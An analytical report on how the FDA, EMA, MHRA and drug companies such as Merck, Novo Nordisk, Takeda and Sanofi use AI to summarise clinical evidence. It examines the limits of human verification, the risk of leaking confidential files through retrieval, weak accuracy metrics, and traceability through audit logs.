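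The same announcement gave the best available usage figure: more than 70% of staff were using Elsa voluntarily, according to internal data. Elsa is therefore a normal part of work at the agency, but the figure counts employees who tidy up meeting notes together with those who condense safety records. Makary had told CNN in July that most staff were using the tool for its "organization abilities", such as finding studies and summarising meetings. The number of AI uses the FDA reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center study cited by BioPharma Dive.

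Agents make checking harder because a mistake in an early step may not show in the final text. Suppose a reviewer asks an agent to assess liver safety in a submission. It might search the files, choose six tables, write code to combine them and then draft a paragraph. If the search misses a relevant table, the conclusion can be wrong even when the calculation is correct and the paragraph reports it accurately. A reviewer who reads only the paragraph has no reason to suspect this, so oversight has to include checking the list of files the agent opened.

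On 6 May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0, which can produce documents and charts, analyse numerical data, search the web through a controlled feature, turn scanned pages into searchable text and run agents that staff design. The agency also introduced HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data), a platform that combines more than 40 of its separate systems for applications and submissions. It began connecting the two so that staff could query the agency's data without uploading documents to each chat.

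This could save reviewers a great deal of time. In *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, a law firm's account of a food and drug law conference in May 2026, Turow reports that officials estimated staff used to spend about half their time gathering the guidance, regulatory history and submissions they needed for a review. A drug's history with the agency can span many years, and Fakhouri describes assembling that history as a typical job for Elsa.

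When the software picks the documents from a very large collection, the reviewer also has to find out which ones it picked and whether an important one is missing. A person who uploads three study reports already knows that the answer came from those three.

### The FDA's rule on verification

The FDA's stated safeguard for Elsa 4.0 is that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Taken literally, this requires them to confirm that the model worked from the right documents and that none was missing. They must also verify the analysis, which is feasible when Elsa writes code to calculate a rate, because a statistician can read the code and run it again. Verification is much harder when Elsa writes prose. Nobody can inspect why the model mentioned headaches, for example, but left out a liver result, so the reviewer can only compare the text with its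 sources.

"Output implementation" could mean that someone checks every sentence before using it, or only that a person decides what to do with the text. The FDA's announcement gives no method for confirming that staff carry out any of these checks.

Reviewers also need time to check the tool's output. Athni notes that the health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before it began to rehire some of them, and warns that such sudden cuts could leave the agency unable to check Elsa's output rigorously. According to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026), the agency still had over 1,000 open jobs in November 2026. A staff shortage is also the best argument for the tool, since a reviewer who spends less time collecting documents has more time to read them. That depends on managers, who can leave the saved hours for checking or fill them with more applications.

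Athni raises two further risks. When everyone works from the same platform, an error that Elsa makes in retrieving data can pass into later stages of a review. Reviewers who rarely work through the primary evidence may also gradually lose the skill to notice when a summary is wrong. Both are predictions rather than findings, but the loss of skill would be a particular problem for the FDA because it relies on expert reviewers as its safeguard.

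Steven Musser, who works on food research at the FDA, told the conference that AI does not interpret the quality of scientific evidence. Turow reports his example of a tool that might find 100 papers calling a substance dangerous and three calling it safe, then give those totals without assessing which studies were well run. Musser also warned that a tool can answer the same question differently on different occasions. His first point is probably too strong for current models, which can criticise a trial's design when asked. But the reviewer still has to ask, and then decide whether the criticism is right. When a drug has only one pivotal trial, the approval decision depends mostly on that trial's quality.

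The FDA has been less clear about letters to companies. Officials have publicly said that the agency does not use AI for enforcement or external communications. But at the May conference, officials acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about drug promotion, and the reviewer who spoke to NOTUS in 2025 had been drafting letters to companies with Elsa. A sponsor who receives a puzzling letter therefore has good reason to look up every guidance it cites, though none of this means that a model decided what the letter would demand.

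Fakhouri doesn't believe the FDA uses Elsa for final decisions, and no staff account contradicts her. Her view is informed, but she has left the agency and thinks it discloses too little about how its reviewers use AI.

### Keeping one company's file out of another's review

The FDA holds confidential files from competing companies. According to Turow, the agency is not allowed to look at one sponsor's application to inform its review of another's. A database that links these files makes it easier to break this rule by accident.

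Suppose two companies are developing similar drugs, and the first has told the FDA in confidence that its drug injured the liver at high doses. A reviewer working on the second company's application asks Elsa what safety problems drugs of this type have had. Elsa retrieves a passage from the first company's file and includes liver injury at high doses in its answer. The reviewer then advises the second company to lower its dose. The second company has benefited from its rival's expensive research, and the rival may never find out. Trade secrets about manufacturing or a clever trial design could leak the same way.

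The FDA's usual assurance is that its models do not train on data that companies submit. This keeps a model from absorbing a confidential file and later reproducing parts of it. The assurance does not cover the example, where disclosure happens through retrieval and depends on which files the system can search when a given employee asks a question.

The officials' answers on this were only partly reassuring. Sridhar Mantha, then the acting chief information officer, said that the data in HALO are "compartmentalized and segmented by center" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI*). Turow also describes controls on access across centres, such as those for drugs and for biologics (vaccines and other products made from living material). But two companies with similar drugs will usually both have their files in the drug centre, so separating data by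 centre does not keep their files apart. The FDA may well have finer controls that limit a reviewer to particular applications, but neither Turow nor Eglovitch reports any.

Officials also pointed to Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to databases, because it lets the agency trace what a model retrieved. These traces help the agency discover a breach afterwards if someone reviews them.

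Turow rightly points out that the old systems protected companies partly because they were clumsy to use. A reviewer who needed a separate login and an afternoon to open a rival company's file would rarely do so without a reason. The separation was never perfect, because experienced reviewers remember what they have read. It also has a drawback, since patients in the second company's trial would be safer if the reviewer knew about the liver injuries. That may be a reason to change the rule on what reviewers can share about safety, but the regulator should make that change deliberately, not as a side effect of search software.

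### Who is in charge at the FDA

The people who introduced HALO left soon afterwards. Makary resigned on 12 May 2026, six days after the launch, and Walsh and Mantha had left by July. Kyle Diamantas, who became acting commissioner, said AI remained a top priority. On 8 September the agency partly filled the gap by making Jared Seehafer its first deputy commissioner for technology and artificial intelligence, according to Reuters' *US names acting FDA drug, vaccine chiefs to permanent posts* (2026). Seehafer had been a senior adviser at the agency. The same day, Michael Davis became permanent director of the drug centre and Karim Mikhail of the biologics centre.

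The FDA still has no permanent commissioner. President Trump chose Heidi Overton, a White House aide, in August but withdrew the nomination in mid-November. On 30 November the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that Sara Brenner "will soon take over" as acting commissioner (Inquisitr, *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). Brenner is an adviser to Kennedy and a former second-in-command at the FDA, and has been acting commissioner before. In the first week of December, RAPS's *This Week at FDA* described Diamantas's departure as impending. Kennedy also said that Jeff Vacirca would join early in 2027 as deputy commissioner for drugs.

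Seehafer's appointment gives the agency a senior official to answer for Elsa as a system, which it seemed to lack in July. The reviewer who uses a particular summary is still responsible for it, but must depend on the agency to retest Elsa after a change of model and to find out how often it omits a safety finding. Only the agency can do these checks, using tools such as REN Bench, its automated system for testing model outputs against its own data.

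### Scientific Explorer at the EMA

The EMA has taken a narrower approach with Scientific Explorer, a search engine for precedents that it launched on 4 March 2024. According to EMA's *Scientific Explorer* (2026), the tool first covered scientific advice letters, in which the agency answers companies' questions about how to develop a medicine. It now also covers the public assessment reports that the EMA issues when a medicine first gains approval. EMA staff, members of its scientific committees and staff of national agencies can use it if they already have access to the system that holds the advice letters.

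Before anyone searches, the EMA asks a language model a fixed set of tested questions, or prompts, about each letter, and the model extracts the answers from the text. The search engine then uses these answers as labels, along with the full text and administrative details of the case. An assessor looking for earlier discussions of an unusual trial design can find the relevant letters by their labels, even if the letters use different words. The assessor then reads the letters.

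The EMA uses a private version of an OpenAI model and does not train it on agency data. The agency describes the system as static and states that AI is not generating "new information or text that will be considered in the procedure". This limit is much firmer than the FDA's because it covers the text as well as the decision. The EMA trains users before they start and strongly advises them to verify the source documents.

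To measure accuracy, EMA and national staff extracted the same information by hand from a set of documents and compared it with what the model had extracted. They calculated two figures. Precision is the share of the model's extracted items that are correct, and recall is the share of the items it should have found that it did find. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

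Scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.94, where 1 would be perfect. The EMA takes this as a sign of high precision and reliability, but the score combines precision and recall, so it can hide omissions. A score of 0.89 could mean that both are 89%, or that everything the model extracted was correct but it found only 80% of what was there. The difference matters to someone searching for precedents, because a wrong label is easy to spot on opening the letter, while a missing one may keep the letter out of the results. The EMA's explanation doesn't give precision and recall separately.

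The EMA also reworded some prompts to improve their scores, and if it calculated the final scores on the same documents, they will be somewhat too high. The scores measure how well the model labels a letter, not how often a search finds every relevant case. Full-text search reduces the risk of missing a case, because an assessor can still find a badly labelled letter by a word it contains.

Even so, the design suits the task. On the FDA's risk grid, the model has low influence as long as assessors read the letters it helps them find. An assessor in a hurry could rely on the extracted answers instead, since reading the letters is only "strongly advised", not required. But the tool doesn't produce finished paragraphs that an assessor could paste into a report.

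Scientific Explorer is also designed to search across companies, because a precedent for one company's drug is often advice that the EMA gave to another. The agency responds to confidentiality concerns by saying that users can only search documents they could already see. That is reasonable as far as access is concerned, but it doesn't settle how an assessor should use what they find in another company's letter.

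### REGULUS and shared prompts

Other European tools do write text. The Swedish Medical Products Agency runs AI@MPA, a set of web-based applications that regulators across the EU can use. In 2025 it added REGULUS (Regulatory universal support), a generative tool that processes documents and answers regulatory questions, according to EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026). REGULUS belongs to the Swedish agency, although Turow describes it as the EMA's own project. It is closer to Elsa than to Scientific Explorer because it writes answers to users' questions. Scientific Explorer's accuracy scores therefore don't measure how well REGULUS performs.

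More drafting tools are likely to follow. In workshops during 2025, national agencies listed 61 ways they would like to use AI, which fell into four groups: drafting and summarising, validation and quality assurance, finding information, and other uses. For drafting and validation, the EMA plans a shared collection of validated prompts that staff in any EU agency can reuse, and a pilot "prompt community" to support it. EU regulators have also adopted a catalogue of the AI tools available in their agencies, so that one agency can reuse what another has built.

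The wording of a prompt can decide whether a finding appears in the summary. "Summarise the safety results" leaves the selection of findings to the model. "List every patient with a liver enzyme above three times the upper limit of normal, with the page number" leaves much less to the model, and would probably have turned up at least some of the three patients in the invented example. If experts write and test such prompts once, assessors in small agencies can use them too. But a flaw in a shared prompt will cause the same omission in every agency that uses it, and the original test may not apply to an unfamiliar type of document.

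The EMA acknowledges gaps in research on AI tools for regulatory assessment, including how to validate models and audit their use. European regulators are preparing to summarise documents with AI while the methods for testing those summaries are still incomplete.

The EMA and the heads of the EU's national medicines agencies published guiding principles in September 2024 for staff who use language models. Under these principles, users should be careful about what data they enter, think critically about the output and cross-check it, keep learning how to use the tools, and know whom to consult when something goes wrong. Agencies should define which uses they allow, train their staff and monitor the risks. Both the FDA and the European agencies expect the individual user to catch mistakes, but the European principles are more explicit about the agency's responsibilities to that user.

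### The MHRA's tools

The UK's MHRA described two AI tools it had built for its clinical trials unit in an October 2025 press release, *UK clinical trial approval times twice as fast with AI and reforms*. The Knowledge Hub helps assessors spot issues common in past applications so they can give sponsors clearer advice. The Good Manufacturing Practice Compliance Checker verifies manufacturing documents in seconds instead of hours. The agency also said that AI was scanning thousands of pages of data to flag potential issues for human review, and that experienced assessors still made the final decisions.

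The compliance checker is easier to evaluate than the Knowledge Hub because whether a manufacturing document is present and valid usually has a definite answer. The MHRA can therefore test the checker against documents that its staff have already checked. The Knowledge Hub's list of common problems is a useful reminder, but an assessor who relies on it too much may give less attention to a problem that no earlier application had. Flagging carries a similar risk, which depends largely on whether assessors still read the pages that the software did not flag.

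The MHRA appears to recognise that some uses of AI need more care than others. *Accelerating the adoption of digital innovation across the NHS*, a set of MHRA slides by Harrison, ranks AI uses from low to high risk, with productivity at the low end, decision support in the middle and decision-making at the high end. Officially, all the uses in the press release fall into the first two groups.

### Did AI cut approval times to 41 days?

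In the same press release, the MHRA announced that the average time to approve a UK clinical trial had fallen from 91 days to 41, and its headline partly credited AI. The dates do not support the stronger claim, made in some of the press, that AI caused the fall. Computer Weekly, for example, described a study as showing that assessors had more than halved approval times "by using artificial intelligence".

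The MHRA carried out the study with the University of Liverpool to evaluate a new way of matching the depth of a review to the risk of the trial. They analysed 4,617 applications that the agency assessed between September 2023 and August 2024. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Time to approve UK clinical trials has more than halved, says MHRA* dates the 91-day figure to 2018 and the 41-day figure to June 2025, both outside the study period. Harrison's slides are undated, but they link to a briefing document from 30 April 2024 and still label the manufacturing tool a "proof of concept".

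| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Approval takes 91 days on average |
| August 2023 | The MHRA starts its risk-based reviews |
| September 2023 to August 2024 | The study's period |
| April 2024 or later | The manufacturing tool is still a proof of concept |
| June 2025 | Approval takes 41 days on average |
| October 2025 | The MHRA says AI "is now being introduced" |

The study's period ended ten months before June 2025, so its data cannot confirm or explain the 41-day figure. If the MHRA was only introducing AI in October 2025, the tools can have done little to shorten reviews that had finished by June. Assessors may have tried early versions before then, which could have saved some time. But the study found that 99% of initial applications in 2023–24 already met the statutory limit of 30 days, so AI can have contributed little to that result.

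The published figures also measure different things, since the average review cannot plausibly take 41 days if nearly every review meets the 30-day limit. The 41-day figure probably includes the time sponsors spend answering the regulator's questions, which no tool for assessors can shorten directly. The starting point varies too. UKPOL's *MHRA Celebrates Faster Trial Approvals and Seeks Input on Real-World Data Use* summarises an agency statement that the average time for the combined regulatory and ethics review fell from 150 days to 40.

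Several changes unrelated to AI could explain much of the improvement. The agency cleared a backlog of applications. It also began reviewing applications at the same time as the Health Research Authority, which handles the ethics review, so sponsors no longer had to go through two separate processes. Finally, it introduced a 14-day route for the lowest-risk trials, which it expected to cover about 20% of initial applications, according to MHRA's *New streamlined notification scheme for lowest-risk clinical trials*. If those applications would otherwise have taken the full 30 days, the new route cuts the overall average by only about three days, so most of the 50-day fall must have had other causes.

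The MHRA could measure the effect of its tools directly by assessing similar applications in the same months with and without them, and recording the time taken and the problems that assessors missed.

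## Summarising evidence inside a drug company

By the time a regulator's model summarises a submission, the sponsor has already condensed the evidence several times. Drug companies now use language models to draft study reports, application summaries and answers to regulators. At least one, Sanofi, also gives an AI recommendation to the committee that decides whether to continue developing a drug. The companies have published much more about the time they save than about errors in the drafts.

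### From the database to the study report

When a trial ends, the sponsor cleans the data and locks the database so nobody can change it. Statisticians then produce the tables. A second statistician often reprograms the important ones from scratch, and reviewers look for contradictions, such as 240 patients in one table and 238 in the next.

In *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, Lu, Zheng and Han (2026) of Daiichi Sankyo and Bristol Myers Squibb propose a way to automate the search for contradictions. A language model can help to interpret the tables, for example by matching two rows that describe the same thing in different words. Ordinary programs then do the arithmetic and check whether the numbers agree. A company can switch the language model off for a particular study. This division of work is sensible because tables vary in their wording but follow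 the same rules of arithmetic. However, the system can only confirm that the numbers are consistent, so someone still has to decide which of them a reader needs to know.

Medical writers do much of that choosing when they write the clinical study report. Merck (2025) describes a platform that prepares the tables, drafts the report and passes it to the writers for review. According to the company, a fully reviewed first draft used to take 180 hours on average and now takes 80. The software can produce the text in as little as five minutes, so most of the 80 hours is presumably human work.

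Merck also reports half as many errors in its drafts, counting mistakes in data, messaging, citations, terminology and typography. This total can fall without the report becoming safer. If the old drafts had 10 wrong figures and 30 typing mistakes, removing 20 of the typing mistakes would halve the count and leave every wrong figure in place. Merck does not list omissions as a category of error.

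Novo Nordisk's figures are larger. MongoDB's *From 12 weeks to 10 minutes*, a supplier's page about the company's NovoScribe tool, reports that the tool cut the time needed for a study report by more than 99.9%. But *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026) also lists a company figure of a 90% reduction in writing time. Most likely, ten minutes is the time the software takes to generate the text, while the 90% figure also covers the writers' work.

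NovoScribe uses Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic reports in *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude* that one user can now produce documents that once occupied whole departments, and that review cycles have halved. This may well be a benefit, as Anthropic presents it, but a department also had several people reading the same report, any of whom might have asked about the liver. Novo Nordisk now aims to automate production of the Common Technical Document, the standard set of documents in a marketing application.

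Baser, a health economist, found that every such figure came from a company that used or sold the tool, and that nobody had independently replicated any of them. The companies compared new drafts with their own past performance, rather than having writers prepare the same reports with and without a model over the same period. Merck also rebuilt its data systems and trained its staff, so some of its saving may come from those changes.

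Faster drafting also shortens only part of the process. Baser, citing Certara, which sells regulatory writing software, gives the usual baseline as four weeks of writing within the 83 days between locking the database and approving the report. A tool that eliminated the writing would still leave 55 days.

### A published test at Takeda

The most detailed evaluation, *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025), tested AutoIND, a drafting tool from the company Weave, on two investigational new drug applications (INDs), the filings that let a drug enter human trials. Takeda had written both INDs by hand, and the FDA had already cleared them. The paper is a preprint by employees of Weave and Takeda and a consultant, so the evaluation is not independent.

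The source documents were 119 reports of laboratory and animal studies, about 30,000 pages long in total. AutoIND used OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo to draft summaries of what the drugs do, how the body handles them, and how toxic they are. A writer and an engineer first adjusted the prompts using five reports from each application, and they left those reports out of the quality scoring.

The drafts took 3.7 and 2.6 hours. Experienced writers estimated that the manual versions had taken about 100 hours each, which gives the headline saving of 97%. Nobody timed the manual work, and the AutoIND times cover only the work up to the first draft. If an expert then needed 40 hours to repair the first application's draft, the saving would be 56%.

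One experienced regulatory writer scored the drafts against a list of criteria, and the team converted the points to percentages.

| What the assessor scored | First IND | Second IND |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, all sections | Above 89% | Above 89% |
| Completeness, how the body handles the drug | 61% | 76% |
| Completeness, toxicity | 32% | 59% |
| Emphasis on critical findings, toxicity | 6.7% | 37% |
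| Overall | 69.6% | 77.9% |

The drafts were mostly accurate, but they left out a lot and made important findings hard to spot, especially in the toxicity section, where such flaws matter most for the first people to take the drug. They were also three to five times as long as the experts' versions, with long passages on laboratory methods and too little on results.

Eser and colleagues report no critical regulatory errors, which is hard to accept. They had defined a critical error in advance as one likely to change how a regulator interprets safety, efficacy or compliance. Their examples included giving the wrong "no observed adverse effect level" (the highest dose at which a study finds no harm) and omitting a mandatory analysis of the doses the animals received. AutoIND assigned no-harm levels to test-tube studies, which can't establish them, and omitted the dose analysis every time. The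 assessor may have thought that a regulator would spot these faults and not be misled, but then the finding of no critical errors depends on the regulator spotting them.

GPT-4-turbo is an old model, and current ones would probably do much better, but the older published work is still useful as a warning about scoring. *Using large language models for safety-related table summarization in clinical study reports* describes a contest in which one team retrained a small model on the task. The model's automatic scores rose, but its drafts contained fabrications.

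### Answering a regulator's questions

Regulators send companies questions while reviewing their applications. Companies have told the EMA that they use generative AI, or are exploring its use, to draft submissions and answer these questions, according to EMA's report on AI in 2025.

A model that answers a regulator's question from an incomplete summary can turn an omission into a false statement. Suppose a regulator asks the sponsor in the invented example whether any patient had a liver enzyme above three times the normal limit. If the model searches only the evidence summary, which omits the three patients who did, it may draft the answer "No patients met this criterion." That false answer gives the reviewer a reason to stop looking. For a question like this, a statistician should run the count on the trial database, and the model should at most put the result into a sentence.

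### Sanofi's AI recommendations

After phase 2, a company committee decides whether to pay for phase 3. The committee often has only the main tables and a briefing paper, because the full study report can take months. The briefing paper also covers matters that drug regulators don't assess, such as cost, competitors and expected sales.

Paul Hudson (2026) wrote in *Sanofi CEO*, while he was Sanofi's chief executive, that these meetings at the company begin with an AI agent's assessment of whether the drug should advance. The agent compares the drug's prospects with those of other drugs in development and with other uses of the company's money.

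Sanofi's *AI Across the R&D Value Chain* (2026) identifies the tool as Plai, which Sanofi developed with Aily Labs. Plai uses more than a billion data points to predict a programme's cost, the speed of trial enrolment and the probability of success. It recommends accelerating some drugs and stopping others, and staff can use it to explore "what if" scenarios. Plai does more than summarise text, but its recommendations condense a great deal of evidence for the people who decide.

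The case for such a tool is that people become attached to their own projects. Hudson told Edgecliffe-Johnson (2025), in *How Paul Hudson runs Sanofi's AI ‘Fight Club’*, that five colleagues at an earlier company once blocked his way out of a bathroom because he would not prioritise their medicines. Plai, by contrast, "doesn't have a career at stake". This is an advantage, but people whose careers are at stake still supply its data. Hudson also said that employees who don't want the agent to judge them harshly are improving their work, though some might find it easier to submit more optimistic forecasts.

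An omitted safety finding can also affect a recommendation without appearing in it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a successful drug would earn €1 billion and that phase 3 costs €200 million. A simple estimate of the programme's value is:

Expected value = probability of success × value if successful − cost of phase 3

With a 50% chance of success, the drug is worth €300 million. If including the liver findings would lower that chance to 38%, the drug would be worth €180 million. A rival programme worth €250 million would rank below the drug in the first case and above it in the second. The committee would see a reasonable ranking and correct arithmetic, with nothing to indicate that three patients were missing from the calculation.

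Helen Merianos, who runs portfolio management at Sanofi, recalls that these discussions used to focus on validating the data inputs. She says the committee can talk more about strategy now that automation handles the inputs. That may be a good use of senior executives' time, since they are probably not the best people to check laboratory values. But the company then needs somebody else with enough authority to delay the decision to check the inputs before the meeting.

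Sanofi's stated policy is to keep humans "always in the loop", and Merianos describes Plai as a colleague whom the committee can debate. She also admires the McLaren racing team for being clear about "who has the 'D' in decisions". Neither she nor Hudson says who that is at Sanofi, what the minutes record about Plai's advice, or how often the committee has rejected it. The rejection rate would be informative, although a committee that followed 60 out of 60 recommendations might either have an excellent tool or have stopped making its own decisions.

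Plai's assessment opens the meeting, so it is likely to influence how members judge the evidence. If they wrote down their own views first, the company would also have a record of whether Plai changed anyone's mind.

GeneOnline reports that Hudson has since left Sanofi amid research setbacks. Failed trials are common in the industry, so a few of them can't show whether Plai's advice was good or bad.

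### Decisions that determine the evidence

When a US sponsor submits its phase 3 protocol, it doesn't have to include the committee's briefing paper or any recommendation from a model. It must report serious, unexpected side effects that it suspects the drug caused. Three patients with raised enzymes and no symptoms would probably not meet that test. A marketing application, by contrast, includes the underlying data.

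There is a reasonable argument for leaving these choices to companies. They are spending their own money, and a regulator that reviewed every commercial choice would slow development for little benefit. But these choices also determine what evidence will exist. If the committee approves phase 3 without regular liver tests, later reviewers will not have those results. If it drops the drug, the regulator never receives an application.

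If a company wrongly continues a drug, phase 3 will probably expose the error, at great expense, but if it wrongly stops one, nobody finds out. A company that judges its model by results will therefore learn mainly from the drugs it continued, and a model that underestimates drugs' chances of success could look excellent for years.

Baser proposes that sponsors repeat the main analysis with the AI component replaced, either by the older method or by a plausible worst case, and report whether the conclusion changes. His proposal is for the dossiers that companies send to the bodies that assess whether treatments are worth paying for, where only three of 1,391 documents disclosed any use of AI. A development committee could do something similar on a small scale by asking a physician to write the safety page from the tables, without the model, and comparing that page with the model's version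 before it votes.

### Trials that report to the FDA as they run

The FDA is also trying to see trial results sooner. In April 2026 it announced two "real-time" trials, in which it receives safety signals and endpoints (the outcomes a trial measures) while the trial is still running. AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE is a phase 2 trial in patients with untreated mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer. Amgen's STREAM-SCLC is a phase 1b trial in small cell lung cancer. When the FDA announced the trials, it had received and validated signals from AstraZeneca's trial, while Amgen was still choosing its final sites.

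The FDA and each sponsor first discuss which signals the trial should report. According to Becaris Publishing, software then compares the incoming data with predefined criteria and sends both parties only the relevant safety signals and endpoints. The company Paradigm Health passed on the signals from AstraZeneca's trial.

The FDA therefore gets selected data sooner, and the reporting criteria determine which data are left out. A patient whose liver enzyme level is 4.1 times the normal limit would trigger a report if the threshold were three times that limit, but not if it were five. This rule is written down before the trial starts, so the FDA can examine it by then, unlike the choices a language model makes when it drafts a summary.

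Normally the sponsor analyses the results first and decides how to present them. In a real-time trial, the regulator can see a problem before the sponsor has written about it. The regulator may also see promising or worrying results for a drug that the sponsor later drops for commercial reasons.

Early results are also easier to misread. If a drug has no effect and someone tests the accumulating data at five evenly spaced points, each time using the usual 5% threshold for a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. Statisticians can correct for this if the trial plan fixes the number of looks in advance, but a continuous feed makes it tempting to look more often.

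The FDA's longer-term aim is "continuous" trials, with little or no gap between phases. Patients could get good drugs sooner, since development often pauses for a long time between phases. But the sponsor also uses that pause to read the evidence and decide whether to go on. If the pause shrinks from months to days, the committee will depend more on whatever summary it receives. The sponsor might also take the FDA's silence about a signal as reassurance, while the FDA assumes that the sponsor is investigating it.

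Lawyers writing for Mondaq point out that companies planning a trial for several countries would also have to fit the shorter gaps into a strategy for regulators that may still expect separate phases.

### The early-phase AI pilot

Along with the two trials, the FDA asked for comments on a wider pilot. Its press release called this a pilot for real-time trials. But the FDA's official notice, *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), doesn't mention real-time reporting. It covers AI for recruiting patients, choosing doses, monitoring safety and making "go/no-go" decisions about whether a drug should proceed.

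The notice is unusually focused on what happens inside companies. It contains questions about how to evaluate the quality and timeliness of go/no-go decisions, including "sponsor-internal decision points", and how to measure agreement between AI-supported and traditional decisions. Agreement is a poor measure of quality, though, because a model that always agreed with the committee would add nothing, and when the two disagree, somebody still has to find out which was right.

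The FDA also asks how to measure a fall in late-stage failures that results from better early decisions. A company could also reduce these failures just by stopping more drugs. Suppose that four of ten drugs would succeed in phase 3. A company that continued all ten would have six failures. One that continued only two of the four good drugs would have none, but patients would lose two drugs that work. A useful measure has to count the good drugs that a company stops, which is difficult because the company knows least about them.

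Unlearn's *Our response to the FDA's pilot on AI in early-phase trials* (2026) suggests using "digital twins", AI predictions of how each participant would have fared on standard care or a control treatment, as a better benchmark for early trials. A committee could compare the actual results with these predictions. This could help in a small trial without a control group, but an error in the predictions would look like an effect of the drug. Unlearn sells this technology. Paradigm Health, which also submitted comments, has a similar commercial interest because it describes itself as the sole technology provider for the real-time trials (Paradigm Health, 2026).

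RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics asked the FDA to clarify its objectives and plans, set up a governance structure with specific metrics and goals, and consider aligning its approach with those of other regulators. These requests were fair, because a sponsor could hardly tell from the two announcements whether it would be volunteering to stream data to the FDA, test a recruitment tool or open its own phase decisions to evaluation.

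The FDA had planned to publish its selection criteria in July 2026 and choose participants in August. It then extended the comment period to 29 June, according to *Pilot on Real-Time Clinical Trials*.

On 3 November, Schell, a trade editor, surveyed the year's federal initiatives in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*. He listed the two trials and the request for comments but no chosen participants, and added that nobody had yet shown that real-time reporting would meaningfully shorten development. The pilot is easy to confuse with the separate Expedited IND Pilot, which did go ahead. FDA (2026) announced that pilot's final design on 15 September and began accepting applications.

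## Producing and testing a summary that leads back to its sources

A reader can check a model's draft quickly only if the software recorded where each statement came from. The sponsor or agency has to build in this record-keeping from the start. A fully traceable draft can still be wrong or incomplete, so somebody also has to test it.

### Building the summary step by step

The first step is to freeze the source set, which means fixing which documents and data the model may use, and in which versions. In the invented example, these are the locked trial database and the 3,000 pages of documents. A program can calculate a fingerprint for each file, a short code that changes if a single character changes, so a checker can confirm months later that the file is unchanged. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) explains that researchers who test AI research tools also freeze their document collections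 and search software to make scores reproducible.

The source set should contain full documents wherever possible. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a language model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The test covered only one model and one publisher, but a company that has its own complete study reports can easily avoid the risk.

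Next, the software divides the documents into passages and gives each a permanent identifier, such as the document, version, page, table and row. If the software cuts a laboratory table in half, the model may receive the lower half without its headings and mistake the placebo column for the drug column. Each row should therefore keep its headings, units and footnotes.

When the model searches, the software should log the query, the passages returned and the passages included in the model's input. This log helps to explain omissions. If the draft omits the line "ALT 4.1 x ULN" and the log doesn't contain it, the search missed it, and rewriting the drafting instructions won't help. If the line was in the model's input, the model left it out.

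The team also records the model's settings, the full instructions and the exact model version, because a vendor can put a new model behind the same product name. Even with these records, a second run may produce different text, so the team has to save the draft itself. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* notes that an identical prompt doesn't guarantee an identical output.

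Every claim in the summary needs a source, and one sentence often contains several claims. "Nausea affected 18% of patients on the drug and usually passed within a week" makes two, which may come from different tables. According to *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, existing methods do not check, trace and correct each claim in a long answer separately. A calculated figure, such as a 1.25% rate of raised liver enzymes, may not appear in any table. Its source is the two numbers it was calculated from, 3 and 240, together with the division.

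Attaching sources during writing is better than looking for them afterwards, because a model that writes a claim from memory and then searches for support may well find some, but is likely to overlook passages that contradict the claim.

The last step is to test whether each source supports its statement. Suppose a draft gives the nausea rate on the drug as 12%, but the cited page gives 12% as the placebo rate and 18% as the rate on the drug. A checker who only looks for "12%" on the page will accept the statement. A checker who finds the rate on the drug before looking at the draft will notice the error.

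In *EviSearch*, Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads published reports of prostate cancer trials and fills in a table with 133 columns. One AI agent receives the whole publication, while another gets only the pages it finds by searching. A third extracts its own values before receiving theirs, then chooses the final ones. A verifier then reads each cited page and works out the value itself before comparing it with the chosen one.

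Every value in the finished table had a page and a quotation, and the verifier's reading matched 98.9% of them. But the table was only 91.7% accurate, partly because blank cells contain no value to verify. If people reviewed the cells where the two extracting agents disagreed or the verifier could not confirm the value, about 16% of the table, accuracy would rise to 95.2%. If they also reviewed every cell that both agents had left blank, accuracy would reach 98.0%, but they would be reading 63% of the table. Roughly a third of the errors were therefore in cells that both agents had left blank. Most blanks are correct, because no publication reports everything, so reviewers would have to check many correct blanks to find the wrong ones.

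The extra checks directed reviewers to likely mistakes, but they did not make the system more accurate than its search agent, which scored 92.3% alone. When Ahuja and colleagues deleted every value that the verifier could not confirm, 53% of the deleted values turned out to be correct. It is safer to send doubtful values to a person than to delete them automatically.

### What the Model Context Protocol makes traceable

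The evidence for a summary is often in databases rather than documents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects models to outside data and tools. Each database gets a small program, called a server, that offers a list of operations, such as "get laboratory results for one trial". To get data, the model writes a request that names an operation and gives details such as the trial number and the type of test. The application passes the request to the server, which runs the query and returns the result. The application then adds the result to the model's input. Because the format is standard, a company doesn't have to design a new connection for every pairing of a model with a database.

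The FDA uses MCP, and Turow writes that it lets the agency maintain an audit trail. That trail can include the requests and results if the application saves them. An inspector could then see that at 10:14 the model requested the ALT results of one trial and received 50 rows.

However, the log of requests doesn't show which of the 50 rows the model used for a particular sentence, whether the sentence describes them correctly, or whether 50 rows were enough. Suppose the operation returns at most 50 rows and the three patients with raised enzymes are in rows 61, 118 and 203. The log would be accurate, but the model would never have received those three results.

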